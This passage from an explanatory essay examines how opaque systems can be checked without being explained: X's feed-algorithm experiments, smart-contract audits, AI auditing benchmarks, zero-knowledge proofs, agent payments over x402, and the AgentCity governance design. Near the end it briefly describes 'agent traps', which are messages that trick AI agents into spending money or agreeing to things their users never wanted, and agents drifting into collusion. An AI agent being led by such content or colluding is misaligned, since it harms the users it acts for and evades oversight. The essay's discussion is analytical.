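Researchers can also study a feed by changing what people see and measuring what happens. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts each user followed. They worked independently of X and paid participants to keep to their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

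In all, 4,965 people completed the study. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table compares people who had to switch with those who stayed on the same feed, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
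| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The effects are small. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions on policy and current political news. If opinions followed a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties.

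Gauthier and colleagues also collected data from several hundred participants who installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional media than the chronological feed. People using the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, so those accounts' posts would still have appeared in the chronological feed. This would help explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect.

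It may also explain why researchers working with Meta found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they moved Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. Their test would miss any lasting effect of users' earlier exposure to the algorithmic feed.

However, the two groups in the X study had chosen their original feeds themselves, so they may have differed in more than their earlier exposure to the algorithm, even though assignment was random within each group. The results are also from summer 2023, and X has changed its ranking system a great deal since.

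Other researchers used a browser extension to raise or lower posts in X's algorithmic feed that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues report that this influenced affective polarization. The finding doesn't contradict their own null result, because they compared whole feeds, while the extension moved one kind of post.

Bekavac and Mayer also cite studies from outside and inside Twitter. One randomised experiment found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts that were hostile to other groups. Twitter's own researchers studied seven countries and found that the company's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in all but one.

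These studies support Wolfram's view that people can learn a lot about bias from a system's behaviour, but the studies usually can't locate the cause. A feed could lean to the right because of which posts the system gathers, how it weights replies, or who pays for a checkmark. Researchers can use the published code to identify possible causes like these, but not to measure their effects. Few researchers have had the chance to study both a system's behaviour and its code. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had examined source code directly.

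### What European law adds

X could choose what to publish, but the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes some duties on platforms. Article 27 requires them to describe the main parameters of their ranking in plain language. Article 38 requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to also offer at least one ranking option that isn't based on profiling the user. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to non-public data that they need to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. Article 40 doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code.

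A plain-language description may leave out what matters most. In the example, a company could truthfully tell its users that it considers how likely they are to reply to a post, whether a reply counted as much as five likes or ten. It is also unclear which parameters count as "main" ones. X keeps a list of "evergreen" posts, and the 2025 code contains extra routes for evergreen content to reach the feed, all off by default. The release doesn't include the criteria for the list, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that they would plausibly fall under Article 27 if X uses these routes.

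The audit lets people ask for something more specific than an explanation of "the algorithm". For instance, an approved researcher could ask X to score matched posts twice, changing only whether the author has a checkmark. If the scores are higher with the checkmark, then paying for one helps, and the researcher can learn this without interpreting the network.

X might not comply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches involving researchers' access to data, its advertising archive and its checkmark, which looks like a sign of verification although anyone can buy it. Neither this decision nor the Commission's preliminary findings of July 2024 dealt with the checkmark's effect on ranking. The Commission has also opened an investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU.

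### Letting users choose who ranks

Wolfram didn't want to tell the Senate only what was impossible, so he came up with two proposals shortly before the hearing. Both would at least let users who can't check how a ranking works choose whom to trust with it.

His first proposal would separate the final ranking from the rest of the system. The platform would still store the posts, compute the features and sell the advertising. Independent "final ranking providers" would use the features to order the posts, and each user would pick a provider. These providers might be media organisations, charities or new companies. The provider's program would run on the platform's computers so that personal data didn't have to leave them, and the platform would pay the provider a commission. In the example, one provider could count a reply as ten likes, another as five, and a third could ignore replies.

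Wolfram thought this would also make bans less absolute, since one provider could exclude an account that another allowed. To the objection that people would choose providers who told them what they wanted to hear, Wolfram answered that they would at least know they had chosen this, as they do with a television channel. A platform could also take 80 per cent of the posts it shows someone from their usual provider and the rest from providers with very different results.

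A more serious limitation is that the provider depends on what the platform supplies. If the platform has already narrowed billions of posts to 1,700, a new ranking can't bring back the rest. The provider's own network may also be as hard to explain as the platform's.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, has carried out much of the first proposal. Anyone can run a program that selects and orders posts, and users can add the resulting feed to their app. The program returns a list of posts, and Bluesky supplies their contents. Unlike Wolfram's providers, the people who build these feeds generally run them on their own computers and have to work out for themselves which posts are relevant.

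The larger platforms have mostly kept control of their ranking. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a December 2025 news report about an Instagram tool that gives people more control over the videos they see, but the tool lets them adjust Instagram's ranking, not replace it. The browser extension that reordered X's feed shows that outsiders can re-rank a large platform's posts without its help, at least for people who use the website on a computer.

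We don't know how many people would take up the choice. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 76 per cent were using X's default algorithmic feed, though the chronological feed was available in another tab. Some of them no doubt preferred the algorithmic feed. A platform can also change what it offers. X now uses an algorithm to rank the feed of followed accounts too, according to a November 2025 report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*.

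The second proposal would leave the ranking with the platform but let users choose a "constraint provider", which would write computational contracts about the results. Wolfram's example is a rule that a user should get, on average, as many politically left-leaning items as right-leaning ones, according to a particular machine-learning classifier. The platform would build the rule into training, which works by reducing a quantity called the loss. A simple version might be

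loss = prediction error + λ(*L* − *R*)²,

where *L* and *R* are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning items in the user's feed, and λ determines how much balance matters. A feed with 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other would add 0.16λ to the loss, and an even split would add nothing. Each set of constraints would produce a separate ranking system. Wolfram expected this to be harder to build than the first proposal and accepted that training couldn't satisfy every constraint, for example if it required content that didn't exist.

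Training of this kind encourages balance but doesn't guarantee it. Somebody would still have to check the contract, though they would only need to count the labels on the posts each user received. X's 2025 code can already do a similar count, recording how many left, right and neutral posts a user got in each request, but this feature is off by default.

The count is only as accurate as the labels, and X hasn't published its definitions of "left" and "right". Keeping such records could also reveal a user's political interests. Bekavac and Mayer note that inferring the politics of identifiable people's posts comes close to processing personal data that European law specially protects. A contract meant to give someone a balanced feed could therefore require the platform to collect sensitive information about that person.

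## Can a system be checked without being explained?

The grower whose fruit got the low grade may never learn why the network gave it, but could still ask whether the oracle ran the network named in the contract, whether the same network graded every other grower's fruit, and whether the operator chose it before seeing these photographs. Someone could answer each of these yes-or-no questions without understanding the network's weights.

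There are good reasons to prefer such guarantees to an explanation. An explanation can be plausible but false, and it usually covers one decision, whereas a sound guarantee also covers decisions nobody has looked at. Some guarantees also let the operator keep its network secret, which removes a common reason for refusing an inspection.

But a guarantee covers only the properties somebody thought to ask for. A network that marks down all fruit from one valley can still be proven to be the agreed network, fixed in advance and applied to everyone. The grower would need some other way to challenge the rule itself. Guarantees also take preparation, because an operator that kept no copy of last year's network can't prove anything about last year's grades.

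### What auditors find

Payments on a blockchain are hard to reverse, so people try to find a contract's faults before releasing it. Professional auditors run software tools on the code and read it. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) summarises audits of this kind for 23 clients that found 246 defects.

A project can also hold a contest to find flaws. On the platform Code4rena, contests typically lasted three to seven days in 2021 and 2022, and projects offered between $20,000 and $1 million. Anyone could enter. Experienced auditors judged the reports together with the project's developers, and entrants earned less for a flaw that many others had also reported.

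Some of the tools search the code for patterns known to be dangerous. Others run it on huge numbers of generated inputs, or trace it with unknowns in place of specific values to see which inputs lead to a bad result. The tools are best at finding faults that look much the same in every contract, such as reentrancy, where a contract sends money before updating its records and the recipient's program calls it again before the update to collect twice.

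Two studies from 2023 found that existing tools and methods miss most serious flaws. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, compared 341 serious flaws from Code4rena contests with the kinds of fault that 37 existing methods could detect. They judged that the methods could not detect 79.5 per cent of the flaws, and found the same share among 44 flaws in contracts already in use. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, ran five tools on contracts from 127 real attacks. The tools could have prevented 11 attacks, all involving reentrancy. Those 11 accounted for $149 million of the $2.3 billion lost.

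The tools fail largely because they have no information about what a contract is for. *Shuttle* (Xue, She and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A vault holds 100 coins and has issued 10 shares, so withdrawing one coin should cost a tenth of a share. The contract rounds down to whole shares, so the withdrawal costs nothing, and someone can repeat it 90 times. Rounding down is a fault here only because a withdrawal is supposed to cost something, and the code doesn't include that requirement.

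Human auditors miss flaws too. Zhang and colleagues describe one in a contract of the cryptocurrency project Redacted Cartel that survived several rounds of auditing. The contract used the wrong person's record to calculate how much somebody was still allowed to spend. A friendly hacker reported the flaw and received $560,000. An audit is evidence that competent people searched for a limited time, and it is weaker evidence that a contract is sound if the flaws are of a kind that people often miss.

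### How well AI systems audit

Language models can read a project's documentation as well as its code, so they are more likely than older tools to work out what a contract is for. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test that gives AI agents the code from 40 past audits, which has about 120 known serious flaws. The detection score measures how many of these flaws an agent reports (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026).

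Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test with 26 combinations of models and software. They also tried some of these combinations on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release, so the models could not have read about them in training. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, tested newer models on EVMbench, with and without 83 sets of auditing instructions that others had published.

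*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real attacks from 2020 to 2026. The agents had to start from a contract's address on the blockchain, find the faulty function and classify the fault. Xue and colleagues entered their own system, LucidScan, in a live contest with 896 entrants.

| Test | Best system | Detection result |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
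| EVMbench, repeated in March 2026 | Best of 26 combinations | 47.5% |
| 22 attacks after the models' release | Best of 8 combinations | 65% |
| EVMbench, newer models | GPT-5.5 | 65.8% |
| EVMbench, newer models with instructions | GPT-5.5 | 80.8% |
| Real attacks, 2020 to 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.5% |
| Live contest, ended November 2026 | LucidScan (entered by its makers) | 47.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* names the model behind the first result.

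The best score on EVMbench rose from under half to about four fifths within months. Some of this gain may come from models remembering published answers. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that sells audits, points out that most of the original audit reports were public before the models' training ended. It also checked some of the newer cases and concluded that at least four of the supposed flaws were not real. One required a subtraction to go below zero without causing an error, which the contract's programming language prevents.

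Memory can't explain the 65 per cent score on attacks that happened later, although each of those cases had only one flaw to find. The same model, GPT-5.5, scored much lower on the collection of real attacks, partly because the marking was stricter. It found the right function in about half of the cases but often got either the function or the type of fault wrong. About a fifth of the contracts in that collection also had no published source code, so agents had to work from reconstructed code.

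The live contest is probably the best guide to ordinary use, because nobody had a list of answers when it began. LucidScan came third overall, finding six of the eight most serious flaws and 28 of the 64 in the next category. The organisers confirmed 78 of its 84 reports, which software had filtered and tested before submission. Several members of the team work for CertiK, another audit firm. In earlier trials, running the system cost about $5 per project, so it would be cheap to use on contracts that nobody would pay people to audit.

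False alarms are harder to measure. With the extra instructions, GPT-5.5 made 293 reports on EVMbench, and only 97 matched a known flaw. The others could be mistakes or real flaws that the human auditors missed. OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell which. Someone has to check each one before the developers can act on it.

Even a high detection rate leaves a lot of risk. EVMbench has about three serious flaws per project. If an agent has an 81 per cent chance of finding each one, and the chances are independent, it will find all three only about 53 per cent of the time. Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, has pointed out that defenders have to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Peng and colleagues recommend that AI agents do a first pass and people who know the project then review the code. Models have improved since that recommendation in March, but an important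 contract still seems to need both.

### Proving the lender's guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this for every program, but the fruit contracts are simple enough to verify by hand.

According to Wolfram, a specification can describe what a program should do, like "add one", or what it should never do. The lender's specification is the second kind. The contracts must never finish if the lender has received less than $80,000. For now, we assume that contract C keeps $20,000 for this loan alone.

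Earlier, we checked the final payments for both grades. A proof of a longer program can't list every possible ending, so it usually relies on an *invariant*, a condition that stays true through every permitted step. Let *L* be what the lender has received so far, *s* the least that the sale must still pay the lender, and *c* what contract C can still pay. The invariant is

*L* + *s* + *c* ≥ $80,000.

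| Moment | *L* | *s* | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Oracle reports "Fancy" | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| B pays the lender | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Or: oracle reports "not Fancy" | $0 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| B pays the lender | $60,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| C pays the lender | $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 |

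The invariant holds at the start, because contract A pays at least $60,000 whatever the grade. A report of "Fancy" raises *s* to $80,000, the most the loan can take, and a report of "not Fancy" leaves *s* unchanged. When B pays, *L* rises by the amount that *s* falls, and when C pays, *L* rises by the amount that *c* falls. So no step can bring the total below $80,000.

Once the sale money has gone through, *s* is zero, so by the invariant *L* + *c* is at least $80,000. If the lender is still short, the shortfall is $80,000 − *L*, which can't be more than *c*. Contract C therefore has enough to cover it, and its terms require it to pay, so the lender ends with $80,000.

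The proof also shows which changes would be dangerous. If other lenders can draw on the same reserve, a new step can lower *c* without raising *L*, and the proof fails at that step.

For longer programs, software can look for the proof. Wolfram had a language model write a proof for a Turing machine that adds 1, while a proof assistant checked the work. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, so it rejects a bad proof however convincing it looks. This makes the method well suited to unreliable models, and nobody has to understand how the model found a good proof.

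Failing to find a proof is less informative. When Wolfram looked for a proof that the machine that turns 7 into 9 always adds one, the search went on without finding anything because the claim is false. But a search for a proof of a true but difficult theorem could also go on for a very long time without finding one.

### What the proof leaves out

In the first row of the table, the invariant holds and the lender has nothing. If the oracle never reports a grade, the contracts will stay in that row forever without breaking the specification, because it covers only what must be true when the contracts finish, and the lender forgot to require that they finish. One remedy would be a deadline after which contract A pays $60,000 if no grade has arrived.

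The verifier can't detect such an omission, because it has no information about what the lender wanted. Researchers have looked for conditions that every contract should satisfy. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool called Vultron, which checks that the total amount of an asset held by all parties stays the same, but they note that many lending projects legitimately break this condition. In the fruit example, the condition would hold even if the contracts sent the lender's $80,000 to a stranger. About 40 per cent of the flaws that Zhang and colleagues considered beyond existing tools were each specific to one project, so no general condition would catch them.

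AI systems can help write specifications. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes PropertyGPT, which uses a language model to draft properties for formal verification and recovered 80 per cent of the 90 properties in a test set. This score doesn't measure how many of its other drafts were wrong or useless, so the parties would have to read them. A specification is still easier to read than the whole program, as long as it stays much shorter.

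The proof also holds whether the grade is right or wrong. It remains valid even if a broken lamp makes good fruit look brown. The parties could add a specification that good fruit must be graded "Fancy", but that would require a precise definition of good fruit, and they used a neural network because they didn't have one.

Finally, the contracts depend on other contracts. They would probably pay in a token that stands for a dollar, and that token is also a contract. If it loses its value, the theorem still holds, because the lender receives 80,000 tokens. Other contracts can also change after the proof is complete. Some sit behind a *proxy*, a fixed address that passes each request to a second contract, which an authorised person can replace. Of the 541 attacks in Huang and colleagues' collection, 153 involved a proxy. A proof about the old code doesn't cover its replacement, so somebody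 has to redo the proof or restrict who can replace the code.

### Proving which network gave the grade

The grower still doesn't know whether the oracle ran the agreed network. If the operator published the network, anyone could check by running it again on the same photographs, but the operator may want to keep it secret, and cheats could study a published network for weaknesses. The operator can instead provide a zero-knowledge proof that the oracle ran the agreed network. This is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

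The method starts with a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The operator publishes numbers that fix the network's weights without revealing them. For example, the tiny network from earlier, which computed 2*b* − *s* from the apples' brownness *b* and shine *s*, has secret weights 2 and −1.

To commit to a weight *w*, the operator picks a random number *r*, works out 2ʷ × 3ʳ and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. For the weight 2, with *r* = 3, the remainder is 16. For the weight −1, with *r* = 5, it is 18. (The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 2¹⁰ can stand in for 2⁻¹.)

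A shipment arrives with brownness 0.3 and shine 0.4, or 3 and 4 in tenths. Anyone can work out that 16³ × 18⁴ leaves a remainder of 8. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 8 is a commitment to 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2, with the random number 3 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 29. The operator reveals the 2 and the 29, and anyone can confirm that 2² × 3²⁹ also leaves a remainder of 8. The grower then knows that the committed weights give 0.2, which means "not Fancy", without the operator revealing either weight.

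This isn't yet a zero-knowledge proof, because the results reveal the weights. If a second shipment with brownness 0.3 and shine 0.5 gives 0.1, the grower has two equations with two unknowns and can solve for the weights. A full zero-knowledge proof would show only that the hidden result is high enough for "not Fancy". The operator could do this by committing to the result's binary digits and proving that they add up correctly. Even then, someone who collects enough grades can gradually learn how the network behaves.

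With numbers this small, the operator could also cheat. A weight of 5 with the random number 4 also leaves 16, so the operator could open the first envelope and claim it always contained a 5. Real systems use much longer numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to find a second match for these on an ordinary computer. As with the rigged loan pools, the security depends on a problem that people believe is hard but haven't proved is hard.

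A real network has millions of weights, so checking each multiplication separately would take too long. Instead, the operator writes the whole computation as a list of equations, and the checker asks for a proof of a random combination of them. If even one equation is false, the combination will almost certainly be false too. This can make checking quick, but preparing the proof generally takes the operator far more work than running the network. That work grows with the size of the network and the number of decisions, so a small fruit grader that runs once per shipment is a much easier case than a system that ranks posts for millions of people. The operator could reduce this work by proving only a random sample of decisions, chosen by someone else after the operator has committed to all the results.

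Such proofs could still be useful for content ranking. X could commit to its network and its unpublished scoring weights, then prove how the same post scores with and without a checkmark. A platform could also prove that someone received equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning posts without revealing which posts they were. This would reduce the privacy problem with Wolfram's balanced feed where outside checkers are concerned, but the platform would still have the labels.

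These proofs show that a committed model produced a result from a committed input. They don't show that the photograph is of the grower's fruit or that the network works well, and an operator can commit to a biased network. The grower would want someone to test the network first. The commitment would then ensure that the operator uses the version that passed.

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents that trade or make contracts. Examiners would test whether an agent keeps to its instructions, resists false information and responds properly to ethical pressure. The agent's worst result would determine how much money it could put at risk. Its certificate would be tied to a digital fingerprint of the model, so changing the weights would cancel it. The certificate would also lose force over time.

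Baxi proves that an agent's possible losses, counted as the penalties in its current contracts, never exceed the limit for its level. This follows almost directly from the rule that sets the limit. The proof doesn't cover what happens when an agent signs large contracts and then drops to a lower level while they are still running. Unless the system cancels some of them or sets money aside, the agent will be over its new limit. But if the limit holds, it caps the losses even if the tests are a poor measure of what the agent understands.

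## What changes when AI agents write and carry out the contracts?

Baxi's tests are for AI agents, systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps. An agent working for the grower could find a buyer, negotiate the price, write the sale contract and collect the money before the grower had read the contract. Companies have built some of the parts for this, but agents seem to use them much less than the headline figures suggest.

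### How an agent pays

In a recent demonstration, a marketing agency gave an agent a budget and a practice assignment to prepare a campaign for a new protein bar. The agent bought social media research from one supplier and eight pictures from another, in nine payments, according to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase* (2026). Mastercard is still testing the payment service used in the demonstration and hasn't put it on the market.

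The agent paid through x402, a protocol that began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had long gone unused. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the steps. The agent requests something, such as a weather report, and the seller's server replies with the code 402 and a price. The agent repeats its request with a signed permission to take the money. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the payment to the blockchain and covers the fee. Nearly all the money is in USDC, a token that stands for a dollar.

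This is about as simple as a computational contract can be. If the buyer pays, the seller sends the report. The blockchain carries out only the payment, so a buyer who gets a useless report has to seek a remedy outside it.

Another standard, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), deals with whether the user authorised the purchase. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and has added rules for "Human Not Present" purchases. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists AP2, Stripe and the cloud companies Cloudflare and AWS among those that have built x402 into their systems.

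### Counting the payments

Anyone can look up x402 payments on the blockchain, yet it is hard to say how many of them AI agents made.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments in 280 days on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402, worth $44.1 million in total, or an average of about 32 cents each. Hodge, who works for the analytics company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million. Bitquery, a data company, reports $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone, but this figure covers much more than agents' purchases. Bitquery warns that shop payments, deposits at exchanges and transfers between blockchains look the same in the data.

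Ling and colleagues traced payments on Base to try to find out how much of the activity was real trade. They call a payment fictitious if a wallet pays itself or if the money only circulates within a closed group of wallets. Fictitious payments made up 21 per cent of all payments and 54 per cent of their total value. Another 64 per cent of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets, such as wallets that first received money from the same unusual source. Such a group might belong to someone inflating the figures, or to a company that legitimately keeps wallets for its customers.

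Only 15 per cent of the payments went to someone outside the payer's known group. Ling and colleagues traced $187,861 to services they could name. They could not prove that another $20 million or so was manufactured, so the value of independent trade lies somewhere between the traced amount and $20.3 million.

Faking activity is cheap because the facilitator pays the fees. By one estimate, the fees for reproducing all 136.7 million payments would total about $356,000. The usual signs of fake trading don't help much here. Identical amounts at regular intervals look suspicious among human traders, but a genuine agent that buys the same data every minute produces the same pattern.

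Hodge asked how much of the trade involved AI agents, since any simple script can use x402. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then used two tests to identify agents. The loose test counted payers whose payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. The strict test also required that they had done this for months, and that they had either registered publicly as agents or paid more than one seller. Payers who passed the loose test accounted for 7.5 per cent of the money (about $1.9 million), and those who passed the strict test accounted for 0.6 per cent (about $150,000). Hodge admits that both figures may be too low, because an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price looks like a script.

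In late 2025, new wallets typically made their first x402 payment 73 days after someone put money in them, but in the third quarter of 2026 they did so after only 18 minutes, according to a report by the analytics company Chainalysis described in wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. People are evidently creating more wallets to make x402 payments, though some of those wallets may be used by ordinary scripts rather than AI agents.

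The public blockchain has a complete record of these payments, but it doesn't show who controlled a wallet or whether an AI system decided to pay. Putting contracts on a public blockchain may therefore not be enough to make them understandable.

### Can an agent check who it is dealing with?

Suppose an unknown buyer's agent offers the grower's agent a good price. ERC-8004, a standard that came into use on Ethereum in January 2026, is meant to help agents decide which other agents to trust. It provides a public registry of agents, another for reviews of them, and a third for independent checks of their work.

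*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the registrations and reviews on three blockchains up to mid-May. The registry of independent checks was not yet in use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who look like coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
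| Rated agents with no reviews left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and write the review from there. The scores also have no common scale. One reviewer may report the percentage of time a service was available and another how often it succeeded, and a single extreme score can shift the average. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for the service, but few reviews involve a transaction that anyone can verify. Even proof of payment would be weak evidence, because owners can pay themselves from another wallet at little cost.

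### Why would an agent sign a contract?

The grower's agent can do without a reputation system if the contract makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose two growers share a reservoir, and each has an agent that decides how much water to take. These are each grower's earnings for the season, in invented figures:

| | The other takes a little | The other takes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Take a little | $10,000 | $2,000 |
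| Take a lot | $13,000 | $4,000 |

Taking a lot earns more whatever the other agent does, so both take a lot and earn $4,000 each instead of the $10,000 each they could have earned by taking a little. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who takes a lot pays the other $5,000. If the other agent takes a little, taking a lot now earns $8,000, less than the $10,000 from taking a little. If the other takes a lot, taking a little earns $7,000, more than the $4,000 from also taking a lot, where the two payments cancel out. Both agents now do best by taking a little.

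A person can check this contract in a minute without knowing how either agent works. But the contract depends on a reliable water meter and on agents that respond to money as their owners expect.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement matters for language models. In experiments on shared resources by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, people achieved 37 per cent of the possible gains when they couldn't communicate, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Dante repeated the experiment in 2025 with groups of five language-model agents. The agents achieved all the possible gains when they had agreements with penalties, but failed when they could only talk. The study was small, and newer models may behave differently.

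In principle, agents could cooperate without penalties if they could read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma like this one, someone could submit the program "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise betray". Two copies of this program will cooperate, and neither owner can gain by changing one copy, because the other would then betray it. But even an extra space in one copy would end the cooperation. A more flexible program could run the other program to see what it will do, but if both programs do this, they may run forever without reaching a decision.

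Reading the code helps even less if the agents are language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of weights that neither side can interpret. A contract avoids this problem by putting the commitment in a short program that both sides can read. The agents can remain opaque to each other and to their owners, as long as the contract is clear and somebody enforces it.

### More agreements than people can read

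Agents have no particular reason to keep their contracts short or few, though. If an agent signs 1,000 contracts a day and its owner takes two minutes to read each one, reading a single day's contracts would take more than 33 hours.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading. Agents might bargain over a hotel room for thousands of rounds, trading a better view against a later check-out, because more rounds could get their users a better deal. The final agreement might be easy to read, but it wouldn't show why the guest's agent gave up the view.

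They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. A grower with a weaker agent could end up with terms whose consequences only the buyer's agent had worked out. The grower would then be in much the same position as the buyers of rigged loan pools, who could read everything and still not detect the rigging. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of "agent traps", which are web pages or messages outside the contract that trick an agent into spending money or agreeing to something its user never wanted.

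### Designs for a readable economy

Ruan and Zhang propose a system meant to keep agents' agreements open to inspection. It develops an idea from Ruan (2026). *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* uses "Logic Monopoly" to describe a situation in which agents make their own plans, carry them out and judge the results with no outside check. As a remedy, Ruan proposes a separation of powers like that between a parliament, a government and the courts.

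In AgentCity, agents write the rules, ordinary software carries them out and people settle disputes. The contracts form three tiers:

- Foundational contracts set the purpose of the system and its hard limits, and link every agent to a responsible person. People write them, and agents can't change them.
- Meta-contracts set the procedures for proposing, voting, carrying out work and judging it. People write these too.
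- Operational contracts cover particular jobs, with their tasks, budgets, deadlines and required quality. Agents decide on these by vote.

Once the agents have approved a proposal for an operational contract, a special agent called the Codifier produces the code by choosing a template and filling in the values. A program checks that each value matches the proposal. This should make the contracts much easier to read. Someone who has studied the template for a fruit sale only needs to look at the two prices and the deadline in each new sale. But agents can only make agreements that the templates cover.

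Before the Codifier starts, another program checks the proposal against the foundational contracts. Ruan and Zhang say this makes unconstitutional rules "impossible, not merely punishable". But the program checks only four things: the budget, whether agents have the necessary abilities, the separation of powers and the order of the tasks. A contract to grade fruit with a network that marks down everything from one valley could pass all four checks.

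### A measure of what people can inspect

Ruan and Zhang also offer a way to measure how much of such a system is hidden. They draw it as a network in which each link shows that one piece of software uses another. If *E* is the number of links and *V* is the number that a given person can see, the "Implementation Gap" for that person is

*G* = 1 − *V*/*E*.

Suppose a fruit trade involves 40 programs that each use three others, which makes 120 links. If the grower can see only the 30 links inside their own business, the gap is 1 − 30/120 = 0.75. AgentCity would record every link on a public blockchain, so all 120 would be visible and the gap would be zero.

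That would reveal some dangers. For example, a map of the ten growers' contracts would show that all ten connect to the same neural network.

However, the measure counts links that people *can* see, whether or not anyone looks at them or understands them. An economy of 10,000 programs that each use ten others has 100,000 links. Its gap on the blockchain is also zero, but someone who spent a minute on each link would need about ten months of full-time work. Ruan and Zhang say that nobody can inspect every link once there are far more than a thousand. The measure also leaves out what happens inside each program, so the gap would be zero even if a neural network that nobody understood made all the decisions. Even a complete map of the links doesn't determine what will happen, as the example of the four companies with credit default swaps showed.

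### What has anyone tested?

Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment that should show whether agents obey contracts more reliably than written instructions. In it, 200 agents, some cooperative, some selfish and some hostile, will share a pool of resources and work on 250 tasks over 200 rounds. Halfway through, 15 more hostile agents will arrive and 20 of the most reputable agents will leave. The experiment will compare four versions of the system, ranging from one without rules to the full design.

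The April 2026 paper gives no results from this experiment. It reports only that the setup proved workable in small trials with five agents and simulated contracts.

Even a success would provide little evidence about human understanding, because none of the 23 main hypotheses concerns whether a person can read the contracts, predict their effects or find a fault in them. The human judges are also simulated, by a program that always applies the same rules.

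The central claim is also doubtful. Ruan and Zhang argue that if every agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will serve people's interests. But Ruan's own earlier paper lists "emergent misalignment" among the problems to solve, meaning that agents that each behave well can still drift into collusion as they interact. The flash crash also seems to have happened without any program violating its instructions. AgentCity looks for groups of agents that vote alike, but the main test uses five agents that submit identical votes, which is the easiest case to detect.

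Ruan's design is even further from being tested. His paper illustrates it with an imagined transfer of money between countries. The design contains more than sixty named institutions, which people would also have to understand. It also uses a NetX token, so his employer, the NetX Foundation, has a commercial interest in it.

### Letting machines watch the machines

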